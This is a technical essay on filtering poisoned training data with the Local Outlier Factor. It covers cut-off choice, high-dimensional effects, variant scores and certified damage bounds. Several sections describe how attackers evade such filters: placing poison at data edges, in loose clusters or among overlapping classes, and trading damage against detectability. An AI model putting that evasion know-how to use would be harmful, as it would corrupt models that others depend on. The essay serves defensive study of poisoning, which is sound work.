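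The scikit-learn documentation warns against using the novelty-mode methods on the data given to `fit`, because each example would then count as its own neighbour. The correct scores for those data are in `negative_outlier_factor_`. Scikit-learn reverses the sign of LOF, so lower values indicate stronger outliers. An LOF score of 3 appears as −3 in `score_samples` and, with the default cut-off, as −1.5 in `decision_function`. Removing the examples with the highest values would therefore delete the most ordinary ones and keep the outliers.

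### Where to set the cut-off

The simplest rule is to remove every example whose LOF score exceeds a fixed threshold. By default, scikit-learn uses 1.5 and attributes this value to the original paper. But Breunig and colleagues never propose it as a general threshold. They use it only to decide which German footballers to discuss, and 5 of the 375 players exceed it. Each player's score was the maximum over k from 30 to 50, whereas scikit-learn applies the threshold to scores from a single k.

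A fixed cut-off score can leave a data set untouched if nothing stands out, but the same score can be extreme in one data set and common in another. In the hockey tests, the highest score was 2.4 when the features included penalty minutes. When the features were games played, goals and shooting percentage, the highest score was 6.0, and a player with 2.5 came third. A user who sets the cut-off at 1.5 therefore can't tell from that number how many clean examples the filter will remove.

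Removing a fixed share of the data controls how many examples are removed but requires a guess at how much poison there is. If 300 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a share of 5% removes 500 examples, at least 200 of them clean, while a share of 1% leaves at least 200 poisoned examples. Without an attack, both shares remove only clean examples. In scikit-learn, the "contamination" parameter sets the share and can be any number above 0 and up to 0.5. Until version 0.22, the default was 0.1, so older code that did not set the parameter flagged a tenth of any data set.

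Removing too much data is not always harmful. In *SoftPatch+*, accuracy in detecting anomalous images usually dropped when the filter removed less than 10% or more than 35% of the features taken from image patches. Removing even more tended to help with locating the anomalies within an image. Those features are probably very repetitive, and a classifier that depends on rare examples may tolerate much less removal.

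With trusted data, the user can split the data in two, use one part as the reference data, score the other part against it, and set the cut-off at, for example, the 99th percentile of those scores. In novelty mode, setting `contamination` to 0.01 does nearly the same without a split, because scikit-learn places the cut-off so that 1% of the examples passed to `fit` score above it. The split is more accurate because each example in the reference data affects the density around its neighbours, while a new example does not.

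If 10,000 new examples are all clean and come from the same source as the trusted data, a 99th-percentile cut-off removes about 100 of them. If there is an attack, it removes about as many clean examples, plus any poison it catches. Removing 100 examples is therefore no sign of poisoning. The actual number varies, mainly because the user has to estimate the percentile. With 1,000 held-out trusted examples, only about ten scores lie above the cut-off, and anything from about 45 to 175 removals would be unremarkable. With 10,000 held-out examples, the range narrows to about 75 to 130. If the filter removes 400, something has changed, but the cause could be a new kind of clean data as easily as an attack.

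When trusted data exist, the best cut-off is a percentile of their scores, because this is the only one of these rules that lets the user choose in advance how many clean examples to lose. Without trusted data, removing a fixed share of the examples at least limits that loss. A cut-off is easier to justify where scores are sparse than in the middle of a continuous run of similar scores, where small changes in k will decide which examples are removed.

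### Turning scores into probabilities

Several researchers have tried to convert raw scores into probabilities, which would make a cut-off easier to choose. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 does not achieve this, because the highest-scoring point gets a 1 even in clean data. Muhr and colleagues describe two models by Gao and Tan (2006). One assumes that the probability of being an outlier follows an S-shaped curve as the score rises. The other treats the scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for normal points and one for outliers. According to Kriegel and colleagues (2011), the procedure used to fit both models often labels either every point an outlier or none. They instead fit a single Gaussian or Gamma distribution to all the scores and report how far up that distribution each score lies. A related method, LoOP, builds a conversion to probabilities into simplified LOF.

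Muhr and colleagues propose converting a point's distance to its neighbours into a percentage by comparing it with other distances in the data. A result of 99% means that the distance is among the largest 1%. When they used all the distances in a data set, even outliers often got low percentages, because near neighbours are closer together than most pairs of points. Using only distances to the closest reference points worked better. On one set of heart recordings, the contrast was greatest with the 90 or 99 closest points, and a cut-off of about 95% suited the data. The conversion keeps the ranking, so it does not detect any more outliers, and they concede that the cut-off still depends on knowledge of the data. They tested it on scores that are themselves distances, whereas an LOF score is a ratio, so a user who has trusted data can more easily report the share of held-out trusted examples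 that score at least as high.

The probability that an example is poisoned depends partly on how common poison is, so neither the LOF score nor the cut-off gives it alone. Suppose that a 99th-percentile cut-off removes 100 of 10,000 clean examples and 80% of the poisoned ones. If there are 100 poisoned examples, it removes 180 examples in total, of which 44% are poisoned. If there are 10, it removes 108, of which 7% are poisoned.

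## What happens to LOF in high dimensions

Breunig and colleagues tested LOF mostly on data with two or three features. Embeddings usually have hundreds, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) argue that the "curse of dimensionality", which leads many people to expect LOF to fail on such data, is really several separate problems, such as distances that become nearly equal, irrelevant features that hide the relevant ones, and slow computation. Anyone running a filter needs to tell these problems apart, because some only change where the cut-off should be, while others hide the poisoned examples.

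### LOF and the d-th root of a density ratio

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The ball that reaches from p to its k-th nearest neighbour contains k points, so the density around p is roughly

density(p) ∝ k / k-distance(p)^d

Anderberg and colleagues use this relation to show that SLOF ignores the dimension. Solving it for the distance gives

k-distance(p) ∝ density(p)^(−1/d)

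SLOF averages ratios of k-distances, and each ratio is therefore the d-th root of a density ratio. The reachability distances in LOF scale in the same way if the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. So if the region around p is S times sparser than the regions around its neighbours,

LOF(p) ≈ S^(1/d)

| Dimensions | Score of a point in a region 100 times sparser | How many times sparser the region must be for a score of 1.5 |
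| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 58 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 4 × 10^17 |
| 784 | 1.006 | 10^138 |

In 100 dimensions, scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5 would miss almost any difference in density. The ranking is less affected, because taking a root preserves the order of the scores and shrinks the noise. A density estimate from 20 neighbours is typically off by about a fifth, which changes the k-distance by about 0.2% in 100 dimensions. A score of 1.05 can therefore still stand out from the clean scores.

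In high dimensions, though, neighbourhoods become so large that the density within them is rarely constant in practice. Suppose 10,000 points fill a cube evenly and a smaller cube inside it contains 20 of them. The side of the smaller cube is 4% as long as the larger one's in 2 dimensions, 54% in 10 and 94% in 100. When a neighbourhood spans most of the data's range in every dimension, LOF cannot detect a sparse patch within it.

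A point that lies far from all the others can still get a high score, because the d-th root does not limit it. If the k-distances in a cluster are about 1 and a point lies 5 units from its nearest members, the point scores about 5 in any number of dimensions. But typical distances between points grow as dimensions are added, so a point has to lie farther away to stand out.

### Distance concentration

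Distance concentration is the tendency of all distances in a data set to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) quantifies this for a data set with d independent features, each with standard deviation σ. The average squared distance between two points is 2dσ², so a typical distance grows with the square root of d, while the spread of the distances levels off. With normally distributed features and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the distances is about 1 regardless of d. The typical distance is 14 with 100 features and 141 with 10,000, so the standard deviation falls from 7% of the typical distance to 0.7%.

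LOF scores concentrate too. When Angiulli computed them with k = 50 for sets of 1,000 random points, all of them approached 1 as the number of features grew to 10,000. He proves that this happens whenever the features are independent and identically distributed, whether k is fixed or grows with the data. The k-NN distance score also concentrates. Concentration is slower when the features often take extreme values. By his formula, it takes about four times as many exponentially distributed features as normally distributed ones to produce the same concentration.

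This proof applies to points that all come from the same distribution. Poisoned points may come from a different one, and a filter can then detect them more easily because the clean scores are so close together. *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), a tutorial by Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, tests this with 100,000 normally distributed points and one added outlier that lies 2 standard deviations from the mean in every feature. The outlier stands out more as the number of features grows.

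A rough calculation shows why. With one feature, nearly 5% of the clean points lie at least as far out as the added one. With 10 features, the added point is 6.3 units from the centre, about as far as the farthest of 100,000 clean points. With 100 features, it is 20 units from the centre, while the farthest clean point is about 13 units away. Each extra feature adds evidence that the added point is an outlier. Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration is not in itself the main problem with high-dimensional data.

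Zimek and colleagues note that concentration can make scores look virtually identical, so that choosing a threshold by looking at them is almost impossible, even though the ranking may still be good. Setting the threshold at a percentile of trusted scores avoids this difficulty, because the threshold then adapts to the range of clean scores, however narrow. The program must also store enough decimal places, since rounding to two would make many different scores equal.

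### Irrelevant features

The added point in that test was unusual in every feature. In a second test with 100 features, Zimek and colleagues placed the outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in only some features and drew its other values from the same distribution as the rest of the data. The other features masked the outlier more as the number of unusual features fell.

The average distances show how fast the signal fades. If j of d features set the outlier apart, its average squared distance from a clean point is 2d + 3j, while two clean points are 2d apart. Its LOF score is then very roughly

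√(1 + 1.5 · j/d)

With d = 100, this gives a score of 1.58 if all the features are unusual, 1.32 if half of them are, and 1.07 if 10 are. The outlier is farther from the centre than the most extreme of 100,000 clean points only if at least about a quarter of its features are unusual. For a backdoor trigger that changes 9 of 784 pixels by a similar amount, the score is 1.009. Real pixels are neither independent nor normally distributed, so this is only an illustration, but Euclidean distance sums squared differences over all the pixels, so a small patch has little effect on it.

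Checking each feature separately for extreme values does not solve the problem. A normally distributed value lies more than 3 standard deviations from the mean only 0.27% of the time. But Zimek and colleagues point out that only 76% of clean points stay within this limit across 100 independent features, and only 7% do across 1,000. With 1,000 features, a filter that removed every example with an extreme value would delete 93% of the clean data.

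### Hubs

Each point has a list of its k nearest neighbours, so a point appears in k of these lists on average. In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, often appear in far more lists than the rest. Points that appear in very few lists or none are called antihubs.

Hubs arise because points near the centre of the data are closer to everything else. With 100 standard normal features, a point's squared distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a point's squared distance from the centre is 72, its average squared distance to the other points is 172 instead of the usual 200. That makes it about 1 unit closer to them than a typical point is, which is a large difference when distances have a standard deviation of only about 1.

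In Angiulli's tests, hubs were noticeable with 10 features, where about a fifth of the points appeared in at most a fifth as many neighbour lists as the biggest hub. With 100 or more features, the vast majority of points appeared in very few lists compared with the biggest hub. But Low and colleagues (2013), cited by Zimek and colleagues, found that high-dimensional data do not always have hubs and that low-dimensional data sometimes do. A user can check for hubs by counting how often each point appears in the neighbour lists LOF has already computed.

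Hubs make LOF less local. If most points have the same few hubs as neighbours, LOF compares them all with the centre of the data instead of with their own surroundings. Antihubs can cause false alarms, since they may be far from most other points without being unusual in any other way. LOF probably gives them higher scores too, because their neighbours are mostly hubs, whose own neighbours are closer.

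Some methods use the number of nearest-neighbor lists a point appears in as an outlier score, with low counts marking outliers. Angiulli reports that Radovanović and colleagues (2015) found that these counts separate outliers poorly, partly because of hubs and partly because the counts are whole numbers. They proposed increasing k, possibly to near the size of the data set, but warned that this takes more computation and can miss local outliers.

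### Intrinsic dimension

Breunig and colleagues tested LOF on television images, each described by 64 numbers recording how often different colours occurred. They found reasonable outliers with scores of up to 7. If the images varied in 64 independent directions, a score of 7 would correspond to a density ratio of about 10^54. More plausibly, the outliers lay far from the clusters, or the images varied in far fewer directions.

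The d in the d-th root should be the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary around a point, rather than the number of features. For example, if someone takes data with 2 features and repeats each one 392 times, the data will have 784 features, but every distance will grow by the same factor, so the LOF scores won't change. A point in a region 100 times sparser than its neighbours' will still score 10, rather than the 1.006 that d = 784 would give. Angiulli likewise notes that results for d independent features carry over to real data if d is replaced by the number of degrees of freedom.

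To measure the intrinsic dimension around a point, one can count how many neighbours a ball gains as it grows. If the ball contains V1 points at radius r1 and V2 points at radius r2, the dimension is

m = ln(V2/V1) / ln(r2/r1)

If doubling the radius around a point increases the number of neighbours within it from 10 to 40, the dimension is 2, and if the number increases from 10 to 320, the dimension is 5. The local intrinsic dimension is the limit of this dimension as the radius shrinks to zero. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate divides the distance to the k-th neighbour by the distance to each nearer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal of the average. If the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high.

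Even slight noise can raise the intrinsic dimension. If the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet in a space of 784 features, and each feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise alone puts two points about 0.4 apart. If neighbours on the sheet are 0.1 apart, the noise largely determines which points LOF treats as neighbours. The same data may therefore look two-dimensional at large distances and high-dimensional at small ones.

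### DAO, a score that uses the intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension can also differ between parts of a data set, which distorts the ranking as well as the cut-off. Suppose one cluster has 2 dimensions and another has 32. A point whose surroundings are 100 times sparser than those of its neighbours has an LOF score of 10 in the first cluster and only 1.15 in the second. The two points are equally unusual, but LOF ranks many ordinary edge points of the first cluster above the outlier in the second.

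Anderberg and colleagues correct this with dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO). Its formula is

DAO(p) = (1/k) · Σ [ k-distance(p) / k-distance(o) ]^ID(o), summing over the k nearest neighbours o of p

where ID(o) is the estimated local intrinsic dimension around o. Raising the ratio to this power undoes the d-th root. For a ratio of 1.58 in 10 dimensions, the result is about 100, the original density ratio. SLOF is the special case in which every exponent is 1.

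The exponent also magnifies errors. If the estimated dimension is 12 instead of 10, the same ratio gives a score of 251. With an exponent of 784, a 1% error in the ratio changes the score by a factor of more than 2,000.

Anderberg and colleagues first compared DAO with LOF, SLOF and the k-NN distance score on the 480 synthetic two-cluster data sets where LOF and SLOF had lost accuracy when the clusters differed in dimension. One cluster always had 8 intrinsic dimensions and the other had between 2 and 32. When both had 8, DAO was only as accurate as the other methods, but it showed no apparent loss of accuracy as the difference grew. The k-NN distance score lost the most, almost 0.01 of AUC per dimension of difference, because it gives higher scores to points from the higher-dimensional cluster, where all distances are larger.

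They then used 393 real data sets with 2 to 649 features and 50 to 515,129 points. DAO had the best average rank by a wide margin. Its lead tended to be larger in data sets where the estimated dimension varied more from point to point, but the correlation was only 0.23 for its lead over LOF and 0.34 over SLOF. A correlation of 0.23 means this variation accounts for only about 5% of the differences in DAO's lead over LOF.

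The comparison may favour DAO. The researchers again used the labels to choose k for every method, but DAO also needs a neighbourhood size for estimating the dimension. They tried 12 values for this size, between 5 and 780. If they used the labels to choose it too, DAO had more chances to do well. Also, 350 of the real data sets came from one repository of data sets built to contain fixed shares of outliers, so the results may not be independent. The outliers were not poison points designed to get past a filter.

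DAO runs quickly, averaging 0.095 seconds on 1,600 points with 32 features, compared with 0.065 for LOF. But its accuracy depends on the dimension estimator. With an estimator based on neural networks, DAO did worse than LOF and SLOF on some of the synthetic data. A simpler precaution is to estimate the dimension of each class and, if the classes differ, give each its own percentile cut-off. This prevents one class from accounting for most of the removed points, but it does not help when the dimension varies within a class.

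### Projections and subspaces

A random projection replaces the original features with a smaller number of random combinations of them. For n points, about log(n)/ε² combinations are enough to preserve all distances to within a factor of 1 + ε, however many features there were. This makes neighbour searches faster, but it does not increase the contrast between scores. An error of 5% is too large if the scores differ by only a few per cent, and keeping the error to 5% for 50,000 points already requires more than 4,000 combinations. Zimek and colleagues describe a better use of projections, which finds almost exactly the right neighbours by searching the projected data for more candidates than it needs and then comparing their distances in the original data.

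Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This can remove noise, but also the features that distinguish poisoned images. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel that is white in the 1% of images with a trigger and black in the rest has a variance of about 0.01. A pixel that is white in half the images and black in the rest has a variance of 0.25, so PCA is likely to keep the second pixel and drop the first. Zimek and colleagues expect methods that reduce all the data to the same dimensions, as PCA does, to fail when different outliers are unusual in different features.

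Other methods search for outliers in subspaces, which are subsets of the features. A data set with d features has 2^d subspaces, too many to try when d is large. A thorough search also produces false alarms, because almost any point looks unusual in some subspace. Zimek and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a few subspaces without reference to the point being tested.

Feature bagging runs LOF on several random subsets of the features, each containing at least half of them, and combines the scores. The computation grows with the number of runs, and the gain is small if only a few features are unusual. With one unusual feature out of 100, the formula above gives a score of 1.007 on all the features and 1.015 on a random half, if that half includes the unusual one. In his thesis, *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining* (2013),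 Schubert notes that scores from subsets of different sizes are not always comparable and suggests that a fixed size may work better.

HiCS looks for high-contrast subspaces and then runs LOF in each one. Schubert notes that HiCS may find too many subspaces and that the search takes up most of the running time. OutRank instead looks for clusters in subspaces and treats points that seldom belong to one as outliers. If the data contain no clusters, it labels every point an outlier. Both methods could also miss poisoned data, because the attack need not affect the subspaces they select.

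### CFOF

Angiulli's concentration free outlier factor (CFOF) replaces distances with positions in neighbour lists. The score of x is k'/n, where n is the number of points and k' is the smallest number for which x is among the k' nearest neighbours of at least ϱ · n points. Here ϱ is a chosen share of the data, and each point counts as its own first neighbour. An outlier scores high because most other points have many neighbours closer to them than the outlier is.

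For the same five points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, setting ϱ = 0.4 means that each point has to be in two lists. The point at 7 is in its own list and comes last in all the others, so its score is 5/5 = 1. The cluster points score 0.4 or 0.6, depending on how the program breaks ties. Moving the point at 7 to 70 would raise its LOF score from 3 to 45, but its CFOF score would still be 1.

CFOF scores do not concentrate as the number of features grows. For many normally distributed features and ϱ = 0.01, Angiulli's formula gives a score of 0.03 to a point at an ordinary distance from the centre and 0.43 to a point whose squared distance is 3 standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 features, LOF would give the second point only about 1.01. But in a single cluster of this kind, CFOF and the simpler k-NN distance score both rank points by their distance from the centre, so CFOF makes the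 cut-off easier to choose but does not rank any outlier higher.

The exact CFOF calculation compares every pair of points, as LOF does without an index. A faster version estimates the scores from random samples, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of points. Angiulli reports that CFOF probably has settings that rank outliers better than other methods, but a user without labels still has to find them. An attacker can also lower the scores of added points by making them similar to one another and adding enough to exceed a share ϱ of the data, since they then appear high in one another's nearest-neighbor lists.

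### Embeddings

An embedding can reduce the intrinsic dimension by leaving out variation that does not matter for the network's task. For example, two photographs of the same cat may differ in nearly every pixel but have similar embeddings. If the area around a point is 100 times sparser than the areas around its neighbours, the point's LOF score is 1.26 in a 512-number embedding with an intrinsic dimension of 20, but would be 1.01 if the intrinsic dimension were 512. Tests on poisoned data have used both raw digit images and embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions.

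The user needs a trained network and has to run every example through it once. If that network was trained on the suspect data, the poison may have affected the embedding too. A network trained on other data avoids this, but its embedding may not capture the feature that the attacker changed, in which case LOF cannot detect the change at any k. Some attacks may therefore be visible in the pixels but not in the embedding, or vice versa, so scoring both is worthwhile if there is enough compute.

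## Attack points near the edge of the data or the decision boundary

An attacker can lower a poison point's LOF score by moving it closer to the clean data. The attacker can place it at the edge of the data, where clean examples are also sparse, or among the clean examples, where its input is ordinary and only its label is wrong.

### Moving a point towards the edge

We can add one poison point at x to the clean cluster at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the worked example, keeping k = 2.

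| x | LOF of the poison point | Highest LOF of a clean point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 1.37 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |

A poison point at 4 extends the row and gets the same score as the clean point at the other end. A cut-off of 1.2 would remove it, but would also remove the clean points at 0, 1 and 3. With scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5, the attacker can place the poison point as far out as 5, which is 2 units beyond the last clean point in a cluster whose points are 1 unit apart.

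The poison point's score jumps from 1.46 to 1.67 just beyond 5. Up to 5, it is one of the nearest neighbours of the clean point at 3 and lowers the density there. LOF divides the neighbours' density by the point's own, so this lowers the poison point's own score. Using the four clean points as trusted reference data prevents this. The poison point then scores 1.33 at 4, 1.5 at 4.5 and 1.67 at 5, so a cut-off of 1.5 stops the attacker at 4.5. But a genuine new example at 4 would also score 1.33, so no cut-off could separate it from a poison point there.

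The attacker's margin grows with the spacing of the clean points. If they were 10 units apart, the poison point could lie 20 units beyond the last of them and still score 1.46. An attacker trying to place a point as far out as possible would therefore choose the edge of the loosest clean cluster. The k-NN distance score with a single cut-off avoids this weakness because it applies the same distance limit everywhere, but this also makes it miss outliers close to dense clusters.

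Breunig and colleagues tested LOF with k = 40 on data with four clusters and found genuine edge points with raised scores. Every point in the two uniform clusters scored 1. The other two clusters were Gaussian, with 200 and 500 points, and several "weak outliers" just outside them scored slightly above 1. Seven other points scored much higher. The weak outliers were most likely ordinary members of the Gaussian clusters, which have no sharp edge and always produce a few points in their thin outer parts. A poison point placed among them would get a similar score, so a filter strict enough to remove it would remove them too.

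### Most of the volume is near the edge

In two dimensions, the edge is a thin rim around the data. In many dimensions, it contains nearly all of the space. Because a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, the outer tenth of the radius holds a share of

1 − 0.9^d

of the volume. This is 19% in 2 dimensions, 65% in 10 and more than 99.99% in 100. If clean points fill the ball evenly, the same shares of them lie in that outer layer, and a filter that removed the whole layer in 10 dimensions would delete about two thirds of the clean data.

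Normally distributed data also collect in a layer. With 100 independent standard normal features, about 95% of the points lie between 8.5 and 11.3 units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but almost no points lie near it because the region around it has so little volume. As with the d-th root, this effect depends on the intrinsic dimension.

LOF does not flag all these edge points, because being at an edge raises the score less in high dimensions. A point on a flat face of an evenly filled region has data on only one side. The ball containing its k nearest neighbours must therefore have twice the volume of one in the interior, which makes its k-distance larger by a factor of 2^(1/d). That factor is 1.41 in 2 dimensions, 1.07 in 10 and 1.007 in 100. The score rises by even less, since many of the point's neighbours are also near the face. LOF is therefore less likely to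 flag genuine edge points in high dimensions, but it also gives almost the same score to a poison point just outside the data, and there are far more directions in which to place one.

### Wrong labels: pooled and class-wise scoring

LOF does not use the classifier. It uses the labels in class-wise scoring, where the program looks for a point's neighbours only among examples with the same label, but not in pooled scoring, where it looks among all examples.

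Suppose the first class lies at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the second at 10, 11, 12 and 13. The attacker adds a point at 11.5 and labels it as the first class. With k = 2, the poison point's pooled score is 1, because it is surrounded by examples of the second class. (A program that drops tied neighbours may give it up to 1.33.) The genuine examples at 10 and 13 score 1.25, so a pooled filter would remove both before the poison point. In class-wise scoring, the poison point's nearest neighbours are at 3 and 2, its average reachability distance is 9, and its score is 6.

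A point at 6.5, midway between the classes, scores 2.33 in pooled scoring and 2.67 in class-wise scoring. It would get these scores with either label, whether or not it was poison. LOF tends to flag points on the decision boundary when a gap separates the classes, because the boundary then runs through empty space. If the classes meet, points on the boundary have plenty of neighbours and get ordinary scores. There is therefore no general answer to whether LOF catches poison near the decision boundary.

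Paudice and colleagues use class-wise scoring in their defence. They split a small set of trusted data by label, fit one outlier detector to each class, and test each new example with the detector for its label. The cut-off for each class is a chosen percentile of its trusted scores. Class-wise scoring usually works better against attacks that change labels, but it has no such advantage against clean-label attacks, in which the label fits the input.

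Class-wise scoring stops working where the classes overlap. Suppose that the second class lies at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 instead, and the attacker changes the label of the example at 2.5. The examples labelled as first class are now at 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 3. Among them, the flipped example scores 1.27, while the genuine examples at 0 and 1 score 1.4. The flipped example fits in because the first class has genuine examples in that region, and one could equally have appeared at 2.5. A filter that removes examples whose nearest neighbours carry a different label would also keep it, since its two nearest neighbours, at 2 and 3, belong to the first class.

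The choice of which labels to flip therefore affects how easy the attack is to detect. Paudice and colleagues compared random flips with "informed" ones, where the attacker picks the examples that a classifier trained on clean data would get most wrong after the flip. These examples tend to lie deep inside the other class, like the point at 11.5. Random flips did less damage but were harder to detect, because on average they lay closer to genuine examples with the same label.

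### Poison that works without being near either boundary

The damage a poison point does to a neural network can be unrelated to its position among the inputs. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies attacks that make a network misclassify one particular picture. The attacker leaves the training labels correct but changes some of the images very slightly, so that training on them alters the network as training on the target picture with a wrong label would. The alteration an example causes is its gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would reduce the network's error on that example.

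They took 500 poison images made for CIFAR-10 and searched for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. The attack needed only 8% of the images when the network was trained from scratch, but about 90% when only its last layer was trained. At different stages of training, the effective images lay inside the poisoned class, inside the target's class or between the two. Low confidence is commonly used to find points near the decision boundary, but removing the examples the network was least confident about deleted mostly clean data.

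The gradients of the effective images did become isolated early in training. Yang and colleagues detected these images in gradient space by choosing a set of central examples for each class, assigning every example to the nearest one, and dropping the central examples to which no others were assigned. LOF computed on the inputs does not use this information. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) also notes that malicious samples with similar representations often produce very different gradients. In a test on CIFAR-10 in *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones, compared with 200 for random removal. LOF might work better on gradients than on inputs, but these tests did not include it.

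### The trade-off between effect and visibility

In the two-cloud example of Paudice and colleagues, the attack on a linear classifier repeatedly moves a single poison point in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on a separate set of clean examples. The error keeps growing as the point moves away from the clean data, so the point stops only at the edge of the allowed square. An attacker who keeps the point close to the clean data to hide it therefore causes less error.

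The reason lies in how the classifier learns. It minimizes the squared difference between its prediction w·x + b and the label y, which is +1 or −1. Before the classifier adjusts, the pull of one example on the weights w is

pull = (w·x + b − y) · x

The first factor is the error on that example, and the second is its position. For a mislabelled point, both grow with distance from the origin, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the pull when the point is far from the data.

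With these clouds, the clean classifier has a weight of about 0.53 on the horizontal feature. The table gives the pull on that weight from a point labelled as the right-hand class, at four horizontal positions. A positive value means that the point reduces the weight, which harms the classifier. Distances are in standard deviations of a cloud.

| Position | Pull | Distance from the centre of its labelled class | Distance from the nearer centre |
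| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 (limit of the square) | 12.4 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| −1.5 (centre of the other class) | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0 (decision boundary) | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 (centre of its labelled class) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If the filter pools the classes, the attacker can hide the point completely at −1.5, but would need almost five points there to match the pull of one at −4. Scoring each class separately also exposes the point at −1.5, so the attacker is left with positions closer to the labelled class, where the pull is weak or even helps the classifier. The point on the decision boundary has no pull on the weight and only shifts the boundary slightly by changing b.

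The attacker can also choose a compromise. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning (2018)* subtracts a penalty from the damage that the attacker tries to maximize:

damage(x) − φ · Λ(x)

Here Λ measures how easily an outlier detector would find the point, and φ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. A φ of 0 gives the original attack, and larger values bring the point closer to the clean data. In one example, the penalty has no effect while the point is within 1 unit of other examples and becomes infinite beyond a chosen distance, so the attacker must keep the point within that distance of the clean data.

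Each hidden point does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them, and the value of a filter depends on how easily the attacker can add them. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that this may be very easy. Their example is training data from sensors. A few suppliers make most of the devices, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into many. They built attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, and balanced damage against the risk of detection. The attacks got past existing defences even though the attacker didn't know which one the victim used, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. LOF was not among the defences they describe, but the same reasoning applies to it. A filter that makes each poison point five times weaker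 gives little protection if the attacker can easily supply five times as many.

### How much damage a filter still allows

The best argument for filtering is that even a filter that misses some poison points can confine them to a region where they do limited harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) use this idea in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* to bound the damage from any attack, including those not yet invented.

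Let F be the set of input and label pairs that the filter lets through, and let ε be the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones. For any model θ that the defender could have chosen,

clean loss after the attack ≤ clean loss of θ + ε · (largest loss of θ on any point in F)

The loss measures how badly a model fits an example, and "clean loss" is its average over the clean data. The proof takes three steps:

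- Training finds the model with the smallest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so this total is no larger for the trained model than for θ.
- For θ, each poison point adds at most the largest loss in F, so the total is at most the right-hand side.
- Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no larger than its total.

The defender then looks for the θ that gives the smallest bound. Steinhardt and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is 0 for an example classified correctly by a large enough margin and at least 1 for a misclassified one. The average hinge loss is therefore never smaller than the error rate. If some model has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on any point in F, then 3% poison can raise the loss to at most 0.05 + 0.03 · 2 = 0.11, so the error rate is at most 11%. If the loss on a point could reach 50 without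 a filter, the bound would be 1.55, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

They tested two simple filters together. One removes points too far from the centre of their labelled class, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. On pictures of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 (MNIST-1-7) and on embeddings of photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The bounds guaranteed an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. Their own attack put most of its points around a single spot on the border of F. As in the two-cloud example, the attacker placed points at the limit of what was allowed, but here the limit was tight enough to prevent serious harm.

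### Limits of the bound

These guarantees hold if the clean training data represents future data well, the filter removes too few clean examples to change the model, and training finds the model with the smallest loss. The last condition is realistic for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. The defender needs the clean data to compute the bound, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bound to compare filters at the design stage. Paudice and colleagues add that the bound limits the loss, not the error rate directly, and may be quite loose.

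The result also varies between data sets. On IMDB, where each review is represented by 89,527 word counts, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. Most of these words are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the irrelevant words enlarge the region the filter allows without moving the classes farther apart.

Later theory supports this explanation. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear classifier is hard to poison if its classes are far apart and vary little, and if the region allowed for poison points is small when projected onto a line. With no filter, 3% poison raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, but by more than 30 on the Enron emails. The good results on the digits are therefore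 partly due to the data. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron examples nearest the clean decision boundary, the remaining data were still highly vulnerable.

The most serious limit arises when a filter has to estimate what normal data looks like from poisoned data. The filters above used the true class centres. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The poison shifted the estimated centres, so the filter accepted points well outside the original region. With at most 5% poison, the bounds still guaranteed a low error. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning (2019)* considers models that keep learning from new examples, with filters that the attacker cannot influence. Under some conditions, a strict enough threshold prevents the attacker from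 reaching their intended model however many points they add, but under others they can get as close to it as they like.

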